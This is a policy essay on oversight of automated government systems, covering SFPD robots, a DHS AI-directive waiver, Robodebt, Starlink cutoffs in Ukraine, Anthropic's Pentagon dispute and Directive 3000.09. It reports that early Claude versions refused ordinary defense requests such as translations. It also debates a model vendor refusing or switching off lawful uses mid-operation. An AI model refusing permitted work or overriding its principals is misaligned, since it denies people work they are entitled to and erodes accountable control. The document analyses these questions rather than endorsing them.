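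These rules are instructions to officers, and nothing in the robots enforces them. The board checks compliance through a yearly report that the police write themselves. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists seven uses of small throwable robots to locate suspects in 2025, with no complaints and no violations found by internal audits. On 30 June 2026, the supervisors voted 11 to 0 to approve the report and the continued use of the equipment.

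This check works only if the report arrives. 48 Hills (2024) reports that in 2024 Supervisor Dean Preston sent the police a formal inquiry about a missing report and reminded them that state law required one every year. A supervisor can notice a late report, but would have much more trouble noticing that the police had left an incident out of one.

### Homeland Security's waiver

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection. In January 2026 the department listed more than 200 uses of AI, nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* describes several additions, including Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to check people's identities by comparing their faces and fingerprints with agency records.

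In the defense act for fiscal 2023, Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to issue an AI policy, according to Federal News Network, but the department wrote the policy itself. Its Directive 139-08 of January 2025 listed six prohibited uses. A revised version took effect in September 2026, and the department released it in October without an announcement.

| Subject | January 2025 | September 2026 |
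|---|---|---|
| AI output as the sole basis for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denial of benefits | Prohibited | Still prohibited, but using AI to translate or transcribe does not count |
| Improper large-scale surveillance or tracking | Prohibited | Still prohibited, with minimal changes |
| When a person must oversee the AI | When it affects safety or rights, or when the department uses it for significant or final decisions | When its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects ("high-impact" AI) |
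| Chief privacy officer's task | Ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections | Ensure that AI "complies" with them |
| Waivers | No such provision | The chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including a prohibition |

MeriTalk reports that the waiver clause covers "any requirement of this Directive and implementing policy, including prohibited uses of AI". The chief AI officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver. The clause does not permit exceptions to law, regulation or governmentwide policy.

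That limit protects some of the prohibitions better than others. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists six uses, several of which involve breaking the law, which no waiver can authorize. The waiver clause matters most for conduct the directive calls "improper" but that may be lawful, and for the ban on relying solely on AI. If the chief AI officer waived that ban for arrests, an agent would still need probable cause under the Constitution. But a judge might not decide until months later whether a face match alone had been enough, and the agent could no longer cite the directive to refuse to make the arrest.

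An administrative waiver lets one official change what agents and machines may do while the prohibition stays in the published text. An agent who looks up the rule will still find it, but a superior can then show him the waiver. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also has a waiver provision.

There is a reasonable case for letting someone make exceptions, because a department with more than 200 uses of AI cannot foresee every situation when it writes its rules. The new sentence on translation is an example, since a strict reading of the old text might have troubled an officer who relied on a machine translation of a suspect's words. A waiver also exempts only one system, whereas rewriting the directive would weaken the rule for all of them. The department could have rewritten the directive in any case, as it has just done.

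Critics mainly object that the waiver has too few checks. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told FedScoop for *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the chief AI officer can lift a prohibition indefinitely without telling Congress or the public, and without a separate review by the department's privacy or civil rights staff. He said a rule that can be turned off this way is not a rule. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thinks any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explains away conflicts with other policies.

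The critics have the stronger argument, because the department could have met most of their objections and kept its flexibility. It could have let the chief AI officer grant urgent waivers alone, made them lapse after 30 days unless the privacy office agreed, and sent copies to Congress. Congress could still receive the waivers that had to stay secret to protect investigations, because its committees can read secret documents.

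The clause could soon matter because in September ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible criminal behavior before it happens. ICE told FedScoop that it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. FedScoop does not report any waiver by the chief AI officer for this contract, but he has no duty to give notice of one, so outsiders might not find out.

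Officials can also avoid the rules, without needing a waiver, by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The White House budget office requires testing, impact assessments, human training and a way to appeal for every high-impact use, and it told agencies to stop any use that did not comply by 3 April 2026. DHS posted its updated inventory months after that date. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection had moved an identity tool for travelers out of the high-impact category, given no reason, and erased the risk information it had previously entered.

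The department often justifies such decisions on the grounds that a person reviews the output. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defense a fallacy because the AI influences the person who is supposed to check it. The ban on relying solely on AI has the same weakness. If an app identifies someone standing in front of an agent, and the agent glances at the photograph before making the arrest, the department can still say the app was not the sole basis for the arrest.

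Outsiders depend heavily on the inventory to find such cases. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set.

Criminal courts provide a firmer check on some of this work. Peter Hatch, an intelligence official in ICE's investigative branch, said in November that the branch's AI inputs and outputs are subject to discovery, so the other side in a court case can demand to see them. The branch therefore looks for tools whose results it can trace to source documents, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says*. Hatch contrasted his branch with customs officers and the Coast Guard, who have special powers that do not require probable cause. Judges will probably give much less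 scrutiny to a tool that helps agents stop or track people who never face trial.

### Robodebt

From 2015 Australia's welfare agency used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the averaged income was higher, the system could issue a debt notice.

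Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She reports no income for the other 13 fortnights and receives benefits. The system spreads her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. It then treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work, and calculates a debt even though her reports were accurate. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

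The letters asked people to explain the difference. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, and private debt collectors who had an incentive to mention the government's enforcement powers. As a safeguard, markers on the files of vulnerable people were supposed to exclude some of them from the scheme or get them more help, but officials applied the markers inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed.

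The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each, The New Daily (2023) reports. Several people killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for false debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher number of victims, more than 500,000.

Officials were warned from the beginning, starting with legal advice in 2014 that income averaging would not be lawful. In 2016, people who challenged their debts began to win at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, gave detailed reasons for finding the method unlawful, in the first of five such rulings. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal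 had rejected income averaging, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

The scheme survived these rulings because the tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not order the department to change the formula for everyone else. The tribunal made only about one such ruling for every 900 people who paid. In the American troop cases, by contrast, a single injunction could cover a whole deployment.

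The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, did not appeal Carney's rulings or the similar ones that followed, The Canberra Times reports. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases and any findings about the scheme would have become public. The royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued averaging. The commission also found that the lack of appeals shielded the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, from bad publicity.

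Whatever the officials' motives, the government had less to lose by giving up one debt, worth perhaps A$2,000, than by appealing in public, where a loss could have ended the whole scheme. People who had not challenged their debts had no easy way to learn that others had challenged the same method and won.

Many officials did not read the rulings either. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read a key decision, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per employee per year. One person assigned to collect only the rulings on income averaging would soon have seen the pattern.

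In late 2019 the Federal Court ruled that the scheme was unlawful. In 2020 the government ended it and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims.

The royal commission began in August 2022 and heard 115 witnesses. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to her report, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. The commission heard that bureaucrats had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The report also examined why government lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner had not stopped the scheme, or could not. It made 57 recommendations, several meant to keep officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again. A sealed chapter recommended investigations of politicians and public servants, and the government released that chapter nearly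 two and a half years later, when the investigations were complete, according to Canberra Daily.

### How fast each control worked

| Case | Control that worked | Time it took | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's robots | The city legislature | One week from the permissive vote to the vote for a ban | A local news site, before the first vote |
| Homeland Security's waiver | None so far | The waiver clause remains in force | Trade press and civil liberties groups, after it took effect |
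| Robodebt | The Federal Court | More than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling | Recipients and tribunal members from 2016 |

San Francisco's board had the easiest task, because the police wanted to use the robots only in rare emergencies and the city lost little by banning that use. To stop Robodebt, the government had to give up hundreds of millions of dollars and admit that it had taken the money unlawfully. A legislature might have moved much more slowly against a system that was bringing in money.

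But the speed also differed because people learned of the problem at different times. State law required the San Francisco police to publish the rule before it applied, and the requirement for two votes gave opponents a week to organize. In Australia, the people who first knew the method was unlawful saw one case at a time, and their findings were not made public. Under the Homeland Security directive, the public might learn of a waiver only if an employee leaks it or a court case exposes it.

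Both agencies could fix much of this with rules about publication. The rules could require an agency to publish any tribunal ruling against an automated method, and then either appeal the ruling or stop using the method on anyone. Waivers could take effect only after publication, with a short exception for emergencies. Such rules would slow agencies down, and a mistaken ruling might halt a lawful program until an appeal succeeded. In a debt scheme, that delay would cost the government some interest. An agency hunting a dangerous suspect would have a stronger case for acting first and explaining within days.

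## Private suppliers in the chain of command: Starlink in Ukraine and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Homeland Security can waive the rules for its own machines. When a government rents a machine, or a service the machine depends on, the supplier can change the rules too. Soldiers may be unable to carry out an order without what the company supplies, even though the company is outside the chain of command.

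A supplier can withdraw its service, restrict what the customer may do with it, or alter it with an update.

| What the supplier does | Example | When the customer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the service | Satellite internet goes dead over part of a front | When the unit loses its connection |
| Restricts its use | A contract forbids certain uses of an AI model | Before signing |
| Alters the product | A new version of a model refuses tasks the old one performed | In testing, or in the field if the tests missed it |

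Commanders can look for another supplier if they learn of a restriction before signing a contract, but not if a unit loses its satellite link during an attack.

### Starlink near Crimea and at Beryslav

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, the company Elon Musk runs. Ukraine's army came to depend on it after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Two episodes from September 2022 are easy to confuse, but the evidence for them differs.

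The first concerned an attack by Ukrainian sea drones on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Operators need a connection to steer such drones and see the targets, as the researcher Sidharth Kaushal explains in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had not been on, and that he had refused Ukraine's urgent request to activate it because he thought SpaceX would become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

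Musk later said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have switched the service on if President Biden had ordered it. The refusal is therefore undisputed, but Musk is the main source for the reasons given.

The second episode became public only in July 2025, when Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in existing coverage during a Ukrainian advance in the Kherson region. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* says the account came from three unnamed people familiar with the order. Staff in California deactivated at least a hundred terminals. According to Brovko, in *Reuters*, this disrupted drones and artillery that relied on the connection, as well as a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink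 shutdown near Kherson in 2022* attributes the order to Musk's fear of nuclear escalation.

SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle News' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. The evidence is weaker than for the Crimean refusal because it comes from unnamed people speaking almost three years later, but their account is detailed. Ukraine retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November 2022, so any outage delayed the advance but did not defeat it.

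If the report is right, the Beryslav case was much more serious than the one near Crimea, where Musk declined to extend service to a new area. At Beryslav, he would have cut off a service that units were using in combat and overruled their commanders on a question of nuclear risk that governments normally decide.

In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine from SpaceX, but did not publish the terms. Isaacson said that SpaceX had also given the American military control over some of the equipment, including where it would work. In September, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the air force, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in a war. The new arrangements made Ukraine less dependent on a businessman and more dependent on a foreign government, which is accountable to voters, though not to Ukrainian ones.

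### The two uses that Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic is an American company that makes Claude, a family of AI models that can analyze documents, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The early commercial versions refused some of their requests, including threat assessments and translations of intercepted messages about violence, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude y la captura de Maduro*. Anthropic therefore built a separate version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

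Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, weapons development and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited two uses, killing with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an equivalent clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

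*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these talks more fully than any other ruling. "Department of War" is the administration's new name for the Defense Department. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

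Anthropic had far less power over Claude Gov than Musk had over a Starlink terminal. It could not see what the military typed into the model, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. To alter Claude's behavior, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before using. The ban on the two uses was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

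Two incidents nevertheless worried the Pentagon. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned how the contractor Palantir had used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael said this raised concerns that Anthropic might make the software stop working and put troops in danger, according to The Standard's *US court sides with Pentagon in Anthropic AI ban*.

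Amodei called the incident a misunderstanding and told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. ENTER.CO points out that the courts have not established what Claude did in the operation.

### The decision of 27 February

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until five o'clock on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth said that if he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to firms linked to foreign adversaries. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

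Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

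The Justice Department later made a much narrower claim. It told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different statutes. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed. The Pentagon still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

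### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted "any lawful use", the term Anthropic had refused. But in July, OpenAI gave a list of limits that was, on paper, longer than Anthropic's. It said its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

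Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI's limits cover only what the Pentagon already considers unlawful. The Pentagon's lawyers would then decide what the limits prohibit, and OpenAI would have little basis to object. In an internal memo leaked in March, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". If the limits also cover lawful uses, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had denied Anthropic, which would make the designation look more like a punishment.

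OpenAI says that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and that it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Musk's xAI also signed with the Pentagon in February, and Google and Microsoft followed a few months later, The Standard reports. The Pentagon could replace Claude in about seven months because it had several suppliers to buy from, whereas Ukrainian troops at Beryslav had no alternative to Starlink.

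### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic challenged the designations separately, because the second statute sends disputes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
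| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Designation permanently blocked | Pentagon may exclude Claude |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, during which it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also claimed at first that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, but it dropped that argument.

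Lin also found that the government should have heard from the company before acting. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) quotes her view that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how the model functions. The statute does not require a bad motive, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded the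 company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk even though the company could not change a model after delivering it. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A military that wants the newest AI has to keep accepting new versions, and the supplier decides how each will behave. The Pentagon's tests may catch an unwanted refusal, but they cannot cover every request a soldier might make.

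Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was addressing subversive or deceptive interference, not a company's open enforcement of known limits on its own product. The wording gives her some support, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority's reading also has very wide consequences, since every manufacturer decides what its product will not do. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. Deference to the president had a similar effect in the first National Guard rulings.

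On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The government's claim is hard to accept, given how many companies sell the military software with built-in limits. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

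The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade weapons development, although RedState, an outlet that supports the administration, reported that the company allowed it.

### The case against a supplier's veto

Voters cannot remove the head of a software company as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued to the D.C. Circuit that decisions about war must stay with officials who are accountable to the president and the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

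The danger is greatest when a contract term is unclear. Suppose a ship's crew uses an AI model to sort incoming missiles, and the model proposes targets faster than anyone can check them. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is autonomous warfare. If the crew has to call the supplier for permission during an attack, the company has joined the chain of command. Even the defense secretary cannot veto the president's nuclear orders, so it would be strange to let a contractor veto lesser ones.

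Michael also worries that a weapons maker using Claude in its design work might absorb what he calls the model's "policy bias" without anyone noticing. LexBlog quotes him as saying, "I don't want Lockheed Martin using their model to design weapons for me."

People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to what another company refuses. A supplier with different politics could decline to help defend an ally or to protect a court from a mob. If the Reuters report is accurate, the Starlink cutoff at Beryslav is the best evidence for this argument, because a supplier acting on his own fears interrupted an elected government's defense of its country.

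### Why ask for terms that repeat the law

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. The legal scholar Michael Dorf thinks mass surveillance of Americans probably violates the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and that current autonomous weapons probably violate international law because they would do too little to spare civilians. If so, a contract for "any lawful purpose" would already exclude both, and Anthropic seems to have gained nothing by insisting on explicit exceptions.

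Dorf argues in *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law, 2026) that Anthropic was right not to trust the Pentagon to interpret the law correctly and obey it. Under a contract clause allowing all lawful uses, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first what is lawful. A company that disagreed would have to prove a constitutional violation, whereas if the contract explicitly banned the use, it could point to the contract.

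Courts are a poor substitute when the people affected do not know they have a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-intelligence program because the people suing could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. A supplier with an explicit contract term could at least assert a right of its own, and it would have the lawyers and money that most people under surveillance lack.

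Sometimes the law has not yet addressed what the technology can do. Dorf notes that in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence, the government could not employ enough people to read everything it collected. AI removes that limit without any change in the law. Agencies can already buy Americans' phone-location records from data brokers, and courts have not settled when this requires a warrant. If a model could combine these records into a file on every citizen, a supplier's refusal might be the only obstacle until Congress or a court acted.

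This is a good argument for explicit limits, but Anthropic's were fragile. A company that cannot see how the military uses its model will learn of a breach only if someone tells it. In the Palantir episode, an executive learned enough about an operation to ask questions, which led the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as unreliable. Other suppliers will probably conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their products.

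Dorf goes further and infers from the Pentagon's refusal that Trump and Hegseth want to use AI for both purposes, but the refusal does not show this. A government with no plans for mass surveillance might still object to a contractor judging whether a particular program counts as mass surveillance. Hegseth's stated complaint was that Anthropic wanted veto power over operations.

A private company can also set its limits without consulting anyone else. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), four organizations argued in a brief supporting neither side that Anthropic's concern with fully autonomous weapons overlooks the danger that semi-autonomous uses of AI already pose to civilians. A congressional committee would probably have heard from such groups before writing the same rule.

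### Serving the legislature and courts, or replacing them

Whether a supplier's refusal supports civilian authority depends mainly on whether it leaves the decision to a legislature or a court. Anthropic refused openly, before any particular mission. The Pentagon could still buy elsewhere, and Anthropic offered to help it switch suppliers. Congress had time and public information, and it remained free to ban the two uses, authorize them, or compel companies to provide them. Under the real-time permission that Michael describes, the mission would have been over by the time Congress heard of a refusal.

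The reported order at Beryslav replaced civilian authority altogether. It was secret and took effect during a battle, and neither Ukraine's parliament nor a court could have reviewed it in time. Crimea is a less clear case. If American sanctions forbade the service, Musk was complying with the law when he refused, and he says he would have deferred to the American president. But the first reason he gave was his own judgment about the war.

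The D.C. Circuit left it to the president and the secretary of war to weigh the risks. That is civilian control in the narrow sense, although the court was applying an act of Congress. It offers little protection if the president himself is the danger. Suppose a president ordered the surveillance of opposition legislators, and his lawyers called it lawful. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the supplier would have no agreed ground for objecting, and it would know from the designation what could happen if it objected anyway.

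Contracts could tie a supplier's refusals more closely to public authority by requiring it to support every use the contract allows unless Congress or a court has forbidden it, and to stop as soon as it learns of such a ban. Injunctions already impose part of this duty, because they bind outsiders who knowingly help officials disobey as well as the officials themselves. A judge could send the order to the company that runs a platoon's software as well as to the Pentagon. Marshals would also find it easier to collect a fine from a company than to arrest a cabinet member.

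A court order to a supplier can stop a system quickly only if the supplier can switch it off, and an owner who can do that for a judge can also do it for his own reasons, as Musk reportedly did with Starlink in Ukraine. Anthropic could not interrupt a mission after delivering Claude Gov, so a court that wanted to stop an unlawful use of the model would have had to rely on the Pentagon to obey.

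## American rules for autonomous weapons: the president's memorandum, the Pentagon's directive and Congress

In June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting its designation in court, President Trump issued a memorandum ordering national security agencies to ensure that no supplier could switch off an AI system American forces depend on. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite its rules for autonomous weapons. Those rules are Defense Department policy, so the executive branch can change them without a vote in Congress.

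### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon adopted its rules for autonomous weapons in 2012 as Directive 3000.09. The revision of January 2023 was the first major update, according to a commentary by Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the new version showed the department was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems.

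Governments have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so the Pentagon uses its own. Its *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by which decisions the operator still makes.

| Kind of weapon | The operator's part | Do senior officials have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets, which the weapon then engages | No |
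| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop an attack, but the weapon selects and engages targets itself | Yes, except for certain defenses of bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons and other equipment |
| Other autonomous | Nothing further after activation | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming |

A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank. If an operator marks three trucks on a road, the weapon that destroys them is semi-autonomous, but if he tells it to find and destroy any truck of that model, it is autonomous. This distinction is harder to apply to a crowd. A commander who designates everyone now standing in a square has arguably selected a specific group, so a drone that then tracked and engaged those people one by one might not need senior approval.

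The directive's central rule is that every such weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. This flexibility is reasonable, because nobody could approve every shot against fifty incoming missiles. But it means that a commander who chooses only the area, the time and the type of target may have exercised enough judgment to comply.

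Pentagon officials have described the rule as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's own category of autonomous weapons contradicts this.

Weapons that need senior approval must get it twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon goes into use, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. These officials check that commanders can exercise judgment over the weapon, that it stays within the intended area and time or stops if it can't, that it resists tampering, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The legal review must consider domestic law as well as the law of war, but it assesses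 the weapon rather than any particular order, which may come years later.

The president appoints all of these reviewers, including Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic. If the president badly wants a weapon, requiring three signatures may therefore give little more protection than requiring one, just as a second nuclear officer adds little if one plotter picked both.

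The review is more useful when someone wants to put an existing weapon to a new use. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. Commanders must also use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. The army would probably need a new review before it could take a drone designed to attack tanks abroad and use it against crowds in an American city. The review would take time, and a working group that includes lawyers and testing officials would learn of the plan.

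But any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive neither defines such a need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. This power is narrower than that of Homeland Security's chief AI officer, who can waive prohibitions. The deputy secretary can waive only the senior review, so the rule on human judgment and the duty to conduct a legal review remain. Even so, a president who wanted to use armed drones on a crowd would almost certainly say the need was urgent.

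Outsiders know little about how strict the reviews are. In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon adopted the directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023, an official said that the department had begun reviews under the new version but that he could not discuss them because they were classified.

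### Weapons that do what the commander intends

Most of the directive's safeguards are meant to stop weapons from doing something their commanders do not want. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. If a commander sent drones to attack members of Congress and the drones did so, the attack would not be unintended under this definition.

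The directive requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. That leaves the legal judgment to the people who receive the order, as military law already does. The directive gives them no new way to learn of a court's ruling or a vote in Congress.

The technical requirements have a similar limit. Designers must protect the software against interference from "unauthorized parties", but a superior with the right password is authorized. Before a weapon goes into use, reviewers must confirm that technicians can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This is a sensible precaution against malfunctions, but it would also let an official quickly remove a limit, such as the court-ordered prohibited zone over the square.

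The directive does not cover unarmed drones, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. Software that finds targets and recommends them to an officer may therefore fall outside it, even if the officer nearly always accepts the recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated.

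A weapon that uses AI must also comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI, but the Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements did not match the department's six tenets for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

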